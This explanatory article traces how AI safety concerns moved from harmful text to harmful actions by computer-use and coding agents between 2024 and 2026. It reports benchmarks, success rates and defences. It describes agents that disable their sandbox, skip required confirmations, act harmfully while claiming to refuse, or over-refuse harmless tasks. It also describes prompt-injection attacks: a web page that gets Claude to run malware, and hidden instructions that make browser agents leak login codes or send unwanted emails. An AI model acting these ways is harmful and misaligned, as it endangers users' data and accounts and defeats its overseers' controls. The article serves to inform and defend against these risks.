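# How Computer-Use and Coding Agents Moved AI Safety from Harmful Text to Harmful Actions, 2024–2026

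## What changes when a language model can act

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a shell command, file edit, web request or click on a screen. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. The distinction between chatbots and agents was never sharp, since ChatGPT already had web search and a code interpreter by 2024. But from October 2024, the large AI companies began selling models whose main purpose was to operate their customers' computers and accounts. While a chatbot can give someone a dangerous recipe, an agent can also wipe a disk or leak a password, even when the user asked for nothing harmful.

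### Safety when the product was text

Before that, a safe model was mostly one that would not write certain things. Late in training, developers taught models to refuse harmful requests. People or another model rated candidate answers, and further training made the model more likely to give the kind that scored well. If a user asked for help building a bomb, that was some version of "I can't help with that". Users looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, for instance by wrapping it in a role-play. Red teaming means deliberately searching for such failures, ideally before release.

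*HarmBench* (2024), one of the standard tests of the period, tested 33 models with 18 red-teaming methods. The tester sent a model a harmful request and passed its answer to a classifier, a second language model that judged whether the text was harmful. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that this classifier agreed with human judges about as often as GPT-4 did. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce text judged harmful, and it depends heavily on who is attacking and how many tries they get.

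Developers report such results in a system card, the safety report they publish with a model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model scored a perfect 1.000 in six of eight categories on the standard set of requests for disallowed content. OpenAI called this set relatively saturated and planned to stop publishing it. Scores on a harder set, modelled on real conversations, ranged from 0.803 to 0.989, so text safety was not solved. Neither set measures harmful actions, such as deleting the wrong folder.

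### The agent loop

Mixing a model's reasoning with actions goes back at least to *ReAct* (2022), which let a model look things up in Wikipedia between steps of reasoning. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes a commercial version in detail. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a folder by putting the invoices together and getting rid of the duplicates.

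1. The harness builds a prompt. The harness is the software around the model that executes its requests and applies permission rules; Claude Code and Codex CLI are harnesses. In Codex the prompt contains a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may touch and when it must ask, the location of the current folder, and finally the user's request.
2. The model produces output, which is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request for one action. Here it is a tool call to list the files.
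3. The harness runs the command. The model itself touches nothing.
4. The harness adds the result, a list of file names, to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The model requests the next action, and the next: open two files that look alike, create a folder, move the invoices, delete four duplicates. Each is another trip round the loop.
6. Eventually the model produces a message with no tool call in it, something like "I've sorted the invoices and removed four duplicates". The loop stops and the user gets control back.

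Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The user may read only the last message, but the agent's real output is the state of the folder it worked in.

Computer use follows the same loop, but the agent's tools are screenshots, mouse and keyboard, which let it operate ordinary software. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes how Claude looks at a screenshot and counts the pixels to the spot where it should click. Claude then receives a new screenshot showing the result.

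Permission enters the loop in two forms. In step 1 it is written instructions, such as which folders the model may write to, and the model may or may not follow them. In step 3 it can be enforced through a sandbox or a confirmation. A sandbox sets technical limits on the files, network and programs an agent can reach, whatever the model decides. A confirmation requires the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. A sandbox can have gaps. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools that a user connects from other sources need their own guardrails.

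Credentials are easier to overlook. A credential, or token, is a secret string that gives its holder access to an account or service. An agent on someone's laptop often runs with that person's rights, so its commands can use any account the person has signed into. It can also read any credentials stored in the folder where it is working. The service receiving a credential generally cannot detect whether a person or an agent presented it.

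Outside text enters at step 4, when the contents of a file or web page go into the same prompt as the user's request. If one of the invoices contains an instruction addressed to AI assistants, the model reads it along with everything else, and if the model wrongly obeys it, that is a prompt injection. Codex ranks the messages in its prompt, with the system's above the developer's and the developer's above the user's, but the ranking works only as far as the model has learned to follow it.

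In a long session, Codex can also lose early instructions. When the prompt grows too large, it replaces the history with a shorter version, which may not fully preserve them.

### Why reading the output is not enough

An agent uses the same command to delete four duplicate files as it does to delete four files that only look like duplicates. A classifier trained to detect hate speech or weapons advice will flag neither deletion. Clicks can also do damage without any unsafe text. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch of computer use, Claude accidentally clicked to stop a long-running screen recording, and all the footage was lost.

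The timing of harm also differs. In a chat, a person normally has to act on a harmful answer before it causes harm, and a filter can block the answer before the person sees it. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, point out that a forbidden tool call may have irreversible consequences the moment it executes, meaning effects that are impossible or very hard to undo. In the folder example, the deletion happens at step 5 and the user learns of it at step 6.

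The hardest case for a text-based judge is a command that is safe on one system and destructive on another. Software teams usually keep a production system, which customers use, and a staging system, which is a copy for testing. Emptying the database is routine in staging but destroys customers' records in production. The command can be identical in both cases, because an address and a credential set elsewhere determine which database it reaches. Anyone grading the transcript would have to know what the credential gave access to and whether there was a backup.

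Refusal training teaches a model to recognise bad requests, so it does little when the request is as harmless as "tidy this folder". The trouble may come from an injected instruction, a mistake, or an overeager action, which goes beyond what the user authorised in pursuit of the user's own task. OpenAI later sorted the risks of its Operator agent by whether the user, the model or a website was at fault. The trouble may even come from a normal command. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through software they install and trust, so an agent that installs a tampered package runs the same command a careful programmer would.

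Text is still useful evidence. A log of tool calls is text, and a monitor that reads it together with the agent's permissions and the state of the system can catch many harmful actions.

### AgentHarm and BrowserART

Researchers could immediately test a narrower question, whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat still refuses it once it has tools. Two groups published answers in October 2024.

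*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each has four versions, which vary in detail and in whether they include hints, for 440 in all. A task requires between two and eight tools, all of them fake, so the email function sends no email. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger and email him. The grader checks that the agent called the right functions in the right order and used the right address, and it uses a language model only to judge whether the email really orders the passport. The harm score is the average credit on such checks. Each harmful task also has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which helps to distinguish refusal from incompetence.

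Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, gave refusal-trained language models a web browser. The final version of their test suite, BrowserART, appeared in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025) and has 100 harmful behaviours. In 47 of them the agent writes and spreads harmful content, and in the other 53 the harm comes from how the agent interacts with websites. One of these interactions is guessing a stranger's password. A single login attempt is innocent, so the test flags the agent when it makes more than three. The team built 40 imitation websites for 77 of the behaviours and watched the agents in person on the remaining 23, which needed the real internet.

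AgentHarm and BrowserART tested several of the same models, first with a plain request and then with an attack. AgentHarm used one fixed jailbreak template. In BrowserART, team members rewrote the requests the agent had refused.

| Model | AgentHarm harm score, plain request | AgentHarm, jailbreak template | BrowserART success rate, plain request | BrowserART, human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
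| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 74% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 22% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.4% | 45.7% | 11% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 25% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 4.3% | 10% | 73% |

The Llama row shows how attack success rates can mislead. The model looks almost immune to a fixed template, but it did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet against people who could adapt their wording. The two benchmarks' columns aren't directly comparable because BrowserART counts attempts, while AgentHarm gives credit for completing the task. Mistral Large 2 had some of the worst results, refusing 1.1% of AgentHarm's requests and scoring 82.2% without a jailbreak.

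BrowserART found the starkest difference between chat and agent behavior. GPT-4o went along with 12% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and attempted 74% as a browser agent. AgentHarm found a smaller gap, with GPT-4o refusing 72.7% of requests in chat and 50.0% as an agent. Refusal rates for the three Claude models in that comparison fell by about seven percentage points each. This is thin evidence because the published percentages fit a sample of 44 prompts, in which case seven points is three prompts.

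The reason for the gap is less clear. Kumar and colleagues gave the chat models dummy tools and found them about as robust as before. In a separate test, they put a very long web page before the request, which clearly made only Gemini less robust. They suspect that refusal training included too few situations that resemble agent work. They also found that some agents apologised and declined the request but continued clicking.

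I would not put all of AgentHarm's numbers down to the models, though.

The researchers' default system prompt encouraged compliance by telling the agent to use every tool it needed and never to ask a follow-up question. When they added an instruction to refuse malicious requests, GPT-4o's harm score fell from 48.4% to 16.6%, but Mistral Large 2's fell only to 69.1%.

The gap persists in newer models. In February 2026 Cartagena and Teixeira tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with safety instructions in the system prompt. In 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, the model refused the request in its final message after it had already made the forbidden tool call. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested five open models of modest size and found that 10 to 52% of the harmful requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. In four of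 the five models, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal weakened when tools were present. Restoring it prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

That last problem, safety by inaction, makes the newest results hard to interpret. *SEAM* (2026) gave computer-use agents tasks that involved a harmful step. Five proprietary models rarely took that step, but three of them completed only 24.2 to 65.5% of the harmless versions. GPT-6.1-sol, at its high-effort setting, took the harmful step in 0.2% of runs and looped until it hit the step limit in 93%.

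### The products

The experiments of 2024 ran on research harnesses. Commercial agents reached customers over the following months:

- **October 2024:** Anthropic released computer use for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a public beta.
- **January 2025:** OpenAI launched Operator, which carries out tasks in a remote web browser.
- **February 2025:** Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a coding agent that works in the programmer's terminal.
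- **May 2025:** OpenAI launched Codex as a cloud service for coding tasks, a month after Codex CLI, the version that runs on the user's own machine.
- **July 2025:** OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which joined Operator's browser to the company's deep research tool and added a terminal and access to outside accounts such as Google Drive.

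## Claude computer use and the problem of injected instructions

When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slow and often made mistakes. It saw the screen only as a series of screenshots and could miss a notification that appeared and disappeared between two of them. It could not yet drag or zoom. Anthropic had trained it to use a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

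The standard test was OSWorld, a set of everyday tasks in web and desktop applications, where a script checks each result. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model that worked from screenshots and 70–75% for people. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports that Claude completed 54.2% of the operating-system tasks, but only 7.7% of the office-software tasks and 7.9% of those that ran across several applications. It had at most 15 steps for each task. With 50 steps and a better prompt, it completed 22% overall.

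Models have since caught up with people on this kind of test. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, against a human score of 72.4%. By July Anthropic had moved on to a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. As agents become more reliable at tasks like filling in forms, they can also carry out an attacker's instructions more reliably.

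### The argument for releasing it early

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and requires stronger safeguards at each level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at Level 2, which requires no special protection against such misuse. Anthropic argued that computer use mainly lets a model apply skills it already has, so adding it did not raise the model's level. Future models would need Level 3 or 4 safeguards, and computer use might make a catastrophe involving them more likely. Anthropic therefore thought it better to release the feature now and encounter its safety problems while mistakes would do less harm.

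The addendum considers each catastrophic risk separately. Anthropic accepted, for example, that computer use might help novice hackers run attack scripts, but thought that anyone who needed that much help probably lacked the knowledge to be an extreme threat. Its testers also found more ordinary abuses, such as creating accounts in bulk and getting past age checks, and judged none of them imminent.

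Anthropic warned users about prompt injection from the start and recommended four precautions:

- run Claude in a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the user's own;
- limit its access to sensitive data;
- let it reach only the websites the task needs;
- keep a person involved in sensitive tasks.

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) also advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

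As the argument had forecast, Anthropic soon needed its Level 3 safeguards, which it switched on in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. The lower-risk period had lasted seven months. Injection was still an open problem when it ended, which supports the decision to start early but weakens the hope of solving the problem in time.

The reliance on safety levels is harder to defend. The levels measure catastrophic risk, which doesn't include a stolen password. The harm an injected instruction can do to someone depends mostly on what they have connected to the agent, and a Level 2 model that is signed in to a bank account can empty it. The argument also doesn't establish that learning required a public release, since Anthropic had found the injection problem by itself, though a public beta does add attackers whom the company didn't choose.

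### Rehberger's web page

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, took no more than three days to test whether a web page could get Claude to download malware, run it and connect the machine to a command-and-control server, which an attacker uses to operate other people's computers remotely. He describes the attempt in *How difficult can it be?*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

Rehberger's first page got Claude to run a command, but when he tried to have Claude fetch the program through the command line, it objected that the address was untrusted and the action potentially dangerous. He then tried a simpler page, with one friendly sentence asking the computer to download a "support tool" and launch it. Claude clicked the link. When it couldn't find the file, it searched the disk until it did, made the file executable, and ran it. Rehberger's server then showed a new machine under his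 control.

Claude had apparently learned to distrust a particular kind of download, but the same download through Firefox looked like ordinary browsing. The page also didn't include instructions to find the file or make it executable. Claude did both on its own, with the same persistence that makes an agent useful, and this helped the page's author.

Rehberger demonstrated the attack on a machine he controlled, showing that it was possible but not reporting a success rate. Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, noted that Anthropic had warned of exactly this, but still found it jarring how easy it was. Anthropic's precautions, all of which operate outside the model, would have contained most of the damage. In a virtual machine with no private data, the attacker would gain only a nearly empty computer, and a short list of permitted sites might have kept Claude from visiting the page at all.

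### Why the model mixes data with instructions

Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which executes it. Programmers learned to send the command and the contents of the field separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command.

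A language model has no such separate channel. Its whole prompt is one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and any of them can influence what it produces next. Markers show where each piece came from, but the markers are tokens too. Microsoft tries to make the boundary clearer with a technique called spotlighting, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a way of isolating untrusted input. The technique still depends on the model treating that input as untrusted.

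Screenshots make the problem of injected instructions worse. A harness can label a file's text as untrusted, but in a screenshot, an application's real buttons and an attacker's imitations are both just pixels.

Even a perfect label would not solve the problem, because an agent often should follow instructions that it finds in its data. A user who asks it to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide, and one who asks it to deal with a colleague's email may expect it to carry out the requests in that email. Whether "download this and launch it" is an attack depends on what the user wanted, so the model has to judge each case, and an attacker can keep looking for one that it judges wrongly.

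This is the main reason to think that no one will fully solve the problem inside the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a fix comparable to the one for SQL injection. OpenAI conceded much the same that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and compared injection to scams, which persist even though people know about them. These statements don't prove that a complete defence is impossible, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have one.

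### Agents in the user's own browser

In 2025 companies put agents into the browsers people use every day. Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant, in July. Anthropic began piloting Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, in August, and OpenAI launched the ChatGPT Atlas browser in October. This reversed most of the advice of a year earlier, which included running the agent on a separate machine with little data and a short list of sites. The agent now worked in a browser that was already signed in to the user's email and work accounts.

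Anthropic describes a user who asks Claude to draft replies to meeting requests. One of the emails contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies. The user can't see the instructions, and the drafts that appear later look normal.

Engineers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed in August 2025 that a similar attack worked on Comet. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit, where an attacker could collect them. OpenAI found another case in Atlas by training a model to attack it. The user asked for an out-of-office message, but the agent followed instructions in an email planted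 in the inbox and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

Anthropic reported that, in its tests for the Claude for Chrome pilot, injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without added safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. It also blocked the extension from some categories of website, including financial services. Three months later, Anthropic had improved the safeguards. On a newer test with Claude Opus 4.5, the original safeguards reduced the success rate from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. The company said that the 1.4% rate was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune to injections.

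Researchers have continued to find ways to attack AI browsers and agents. In June 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four teams had broken AI agents in ten days, with Claude for Chrome among the targets. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes attacks through malicious browser extensions. These were demonstrations rather than thefts from real users, and they don't show how often an attack would work in ordinary use.

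### What an attack rate measures

Published success rates for prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 include 1.4% and 63%, which measure different things. With the new safeguards on, 1.4% of individual attacks by Anthropic's own automated attacker worked. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 63% chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once, using a set of very strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. On that set, the chance was 4.7% with one try and 33.6% with ten.

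If each try has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, all *n* tries fail with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 200 | 86.6% |

An attacker can also spread the attempts across many users. If 10,000 users' agents each read a page whose injected instructions work 1% of the time, the attacker compromises about 100 users with a single page.

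Real tries aren't independent, though. At the other extreme, an attack always works in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other 99, so the average is still 1% but retrying gains nothing. Published results fall in between. If tries were independent, Opus 4.5's single-try rate of 4.7% would rise to about 99% after 100 tries, but the measured rate was 63%. Claude Opus 5 is closer to the second extreme. In Anthropic's computer-use test, the attacker had 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 tries (0.54%) worked. If every try had been equally likely to work, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios at least once, but it broke only one. The average therefore understates the risk for a user whose work resembles that scenario.

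The attacker matters as much as the number of tries. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 has four injection tests of the same models, here with extended thinking and without added safeguards:

| Test | Attacker | What the rate counts | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1,130 fixed attacks that had worked on many models | Any success within 15 tries | 5.5% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
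| Coding | Automated, optimised on earlier models | Successful tries | 7.03% | 0.31% | 0.45% | 0.56% |
| Computer use | Automated, optimised on the test itself | Successful tries | 7.14% | 2.25% | 0.82% | 0.54% |
| Browser use | Professional red-teamers | Successful tries | 31.5% | 0.93% | 29.7% | 3.70% |

Sonnet 5 is the most robust of the four models in coding and browsing but the least robust on Gray Swan's benchmark. Mythos 5 ranks second on that benchmark, yet nearly three in ten browser attacks succeeded against it. The models' ranking therefore depends on which injection score is used.

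Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 tries 20.0% of the time, ten times the rate for Opus 5. Gray Swan built the test with the British and American government institutes for AI security and several developers, so it isn't simply Anthropic's own test. But Anthropic ran its models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. Anthropic also warned that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because participants had developed the attacks partly against that model.

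OpenAI publishes less useful data on injection attacks. It gave an injection rate for Operator in January 2025, but in its GPT-5.2 system card that December, it reported near-perfect scores on known attacks without showing how the risk grew with repeated attempts. Success rates can vary greatly with the environment and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In graphical computer use with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

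A near-perfect score on known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates close to zero.

In the best result so far, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios when it ran with a set of safeguards that Anthropic calls auto mode. The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved the problem in browsers. Auto mode scans incoming text for injections before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Without these safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. But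 the attacker had only ten tries per scenario, and zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% of similar scenarios. The attack rates also don't measure how many legitimate actions auto mode would block.

Newer models have continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but refused openly malicious user requests less often than the other models tested. The smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It did worse on a Gray Swan benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, the setting of Rehberger's attack two years earlier.

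### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Anthropic achieves these lower rates partly by showing the model injections in simulated web pages during training and rewarding it for refusing to comply. The drawbacks for users are small. An overtrained model may refuse to follow a legitimate installation guide, and scanners add some delay and some false alarms, but the agent keeps all its capabilities. Training can't guarantee that every injection will fail, however. The alternative is to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and to limit the harm it can do.

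Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in June 2025 that an attacker can steal private data through an agent that has access to it, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. He called this combination the lethal trifecta. The attack on Comet needed all three elements. The Reddit comment was the untrusted content, the login code was the private data, and the reply on Reddit sent the code out.

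People buy agents for this combination. An email assistant that can't read messages from strangers is of little use, and one that can't send anything leaves the user to send the replies. Cutting off outside communication is also hard, because even opening a web address can send data to whoever runs the site. The rule also covers only data theft. An agent with no private data can still delete files, or join an attacker's network as Rehberger's did.

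*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, which keeps more of the agent's abilities by splitting it in two. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address.

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the document and the address, send one to the other.
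2. A quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes has nothing to act with.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where every value came from and who may see it.
4. Before the email goes out, the software checks a policy. If an attacker has slipped a false address into the notes, the injection can't add a new step, but it could still redirect the document. The policy can catch this by refusing to send a private file to an address from an untrusted source unless the user agrees.

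The protection in steps 3 and 4 doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this guarantee, against 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, and someone has to write the policies.

The seven-point loss is modest, but it applies only to tasks that the privileged model can plan in advance, which excludes requests like "Do whatever this email asks." Computer use is also hard to plan this way, because the agent normally has to see the screen before choosing the next click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested a workaround in which a model writes a whole plan, with branches for what the screen might show, before it sees anything untrusted. The best version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld. An attacker could still alter the screen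 to steer the agent down the wrong branch of its plan.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is less ambitious and easier to apply. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions. The third property includes changes as well as communication, so the rule covers deletion, which the trifecta leaves out.

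Meta's Rule of Two still lets some attacks through. Rehberger's agent read an untrusted page and could run programs, in a clean virtual machine with no private data. The rule permits an agent with those two properties, but the machine ended up under an attacker's control. Willison objected to this combination when the rule came out, and Meta changed its label for it from "safe" to "lower risk."

Under the rule, most of what people want from a browser agent still requires human approval, the last of Anthropic's precautions from 2024. Approval can offer little protection. Forever Security tested the browsers built into five AI coding tools, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). In Cursor, a harmless-looking button on a web page hid a command for the agent. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer only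 had to press Enter to approve it. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had instructed it to. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

Anthropic and Microsoft turned down Forever's reports about related flaws in their own tools, pointing out that developers must first confirm that they trust the project. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Help Net Security that the tools are unusable without that confirmation, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

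## OpenAI's Operator and asking the user before acting

Anthropic had advised people to stay involved when Claude did anything sensitive. OpenAI built that precaution into its browser agent, Operator, by training the model to stop and ask the user before buying something or sending an email. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to subscribers on a $200-a-month plan.

### Sorting actions by severity and reversibility

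Safety tests had mostly sorted requests by topic, such as hate speech or self-harm. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early attempt to sort risks by action. OpenAI separated tasks, the goals a user gives Operator, from actions, the steps Operator takes towards them. It graded both by how much harm they could do to the user or anyone else and how easily someone could reverse the result.

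Suppose a user asks Operator to buy a pair of shoes. Operator can search without asking, because searching changes nothing. It should ask before paying, because buying the wrong pair costs money and takes some trouble to fix. It should also ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI considered some tasks, such as trading stocks, too risky even with the user's confirmation, and trained Operator to refuse them.

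The company then divided the risks into three classes by who or what was at fault. In a harmful task, the user asks for something harmful. In a model mistake, the request is fine but the model gets it wrong. In a prompt injection, a website or an email misleads the model. OpenAI called the party at fault "misaligned" in each case, and Rehberger thought the word made real attacks sound less serious.

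The division matters because a confirmation relies on the user to stop a harmful action. Someone who wanted shoes will probably object to a case of wine, whether Operator chose it by mistake or followed instructions on a web page, but someone using Operator to buy illegal drugs will approve the purchase.

OpenAI relied mainly on Operator refusing harmful tasks. It refused 97% of the tasks in an internal test of harms specific to agents, such as buying illicit goods. Operator was also supposed to refuse some legal but high-stakes tasks, including bank transfers, and did so 94% of the time on a synthetic test.

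Operator's caution also made it refuse many harmless requests. On OpenAI's standard ChatGPT test for unnecessary refusals, it avoided them only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. The harmless requests in such a test probably look more suspicious than ordinary errands, so a typical shopper would have been refused less often. OpenAI said it had tuned the first release to be especially cautious. In May 2025 it replaced the model with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) reported that the new version refused every illicit task in the agent tests, while its rate of unnecessary refusals in those tests fell from 30% to 13%. Many of the earlier unnecessary refusals, then, had not been needed for safety.

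### Thirteen mistakes in a hundred tasks

To estimate how often Operator would simply get things wrong, OpenAI ran the model without its safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected use, such as shopping and managing email. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree, or possibly severe:

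- Operator sent an email to the wrong person.
- It removed email labels in bulk, on two occasions.
- It put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

Actions are hard to grade by type because their harm also depends on scale. Removing a label from one email is trivial, but doing it to thousands can undo years of someone's filing.

OpenAI's main remedy was asking the user to confirm actions, which it said reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%. If 5% of a million tasks went seriously wrong, there would be 50,000 serious mistakes, and a 90% reduction would leave 5,000. This assumes that the 100 prompts represent real use, and that the 90% applies to the number of serious mistakes as well as to "risk" in general. Because the 5% is based on only five events, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.6% and 11%, which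 would leave between 1,600 and 11,000 serious mistakes after the same reduction.

OpenAI gives no calculation for the 90%, but another of its figures allows a rough check. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, Operator had an average recall of 92%, meaning that it asked the user in 92% of the cases where it should have. If all 50,000 mistakes fall into those categories, Operator asks before making roughly 46,000 of them, which the user must then catch, and makes the other 4,000 without asking.

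| Share of mistakes the user spots when asked | Serious mistakes left per million tasks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4,000 |
| 98% | 4,900 |
| 80% | 13,200 |
| 50% | 27,000 |

For confirmations alone to achieve a 90% reduction, users would have to spot nearly 98% of the mistakes put in front of them. That may be realistic for an email with the wrong name at the top, but it seems optimistic for a medication reminder with the wrong date.

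Recall also says nothing about unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and nobody would use it.

### The eggs

Operator's most famous mistake was buying something without asking the user first. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had signed it in to grocery services without thinking about the credit cards saved there. A few minutes after he walked away from his computer, he got a phone alert about a purchase. Operator had spent $31.43, including fees and a tip, on a dozen eggs. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

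OpenAI's policy required a confirmation here, but the company relied on the model to detect when one was needed, and the model had apparently treated a request to find eggs as a request to buy them. A model that makes this mistake may also treat the purchase as already approved. If so, Operator is most likely to skip the confirmation when it has misunderstood the task, which is when the user most needs it, and the 8% average miss rate understates the problem.

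Software outside the model could hold every payment until the user clicks a button to approve it. This would have held Operator's egg purchase for approval, but the software would need to recognise payments on any website.

### Watch mode and the injection monitor

Watch mode was one of two Operator safeguards that depended less on the model's own judgement. On sensitive sites such as email, it paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Watching lets the user stop a mistake, but it takes up the time the agent was supposed to save.

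The other safeguard was a monitor that examined the screen and paused Operator if it detected a possible prompt injection. Willison (2025) relayed an example in which Operator stopped at a page containing the words "I can assist with any user request", and the user had to mark the screen as safe before it would continue.

OpenAI tested the model's own resistance to prompt injections on 31 scenarios that had each fooled an earlier version. The model was susceptible 62% of the time with no mitigations and 47% with only a warning in its prompt. The final model, which had also been trained to resist injections, was susceptible 23% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found one that truly concerned them, which the monitor caught.

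The fall from 62% to 23% corresponds to about 12 of the 31 scenarios, which is too many to put down to luck, so the test can show that the training helped. But it can't show how often an attack on Operator would succeed. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, there are so few that a result of 23% would fit a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 40%. And they weren't random, since OpenAI picked attacks it already knew about and could check automatically. One scenario moves the score by about three percentage points, which is the entire improvement OpenAI reported for the o3 version, which scored 20%.

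The monitor's results look much better. It caught 76 of 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. But real injections are rare. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, the monitor would pause Operator on about 34 harmless screens for every attack it caught. After dismissing that many false alarms, a user may not look closely at the next warning.

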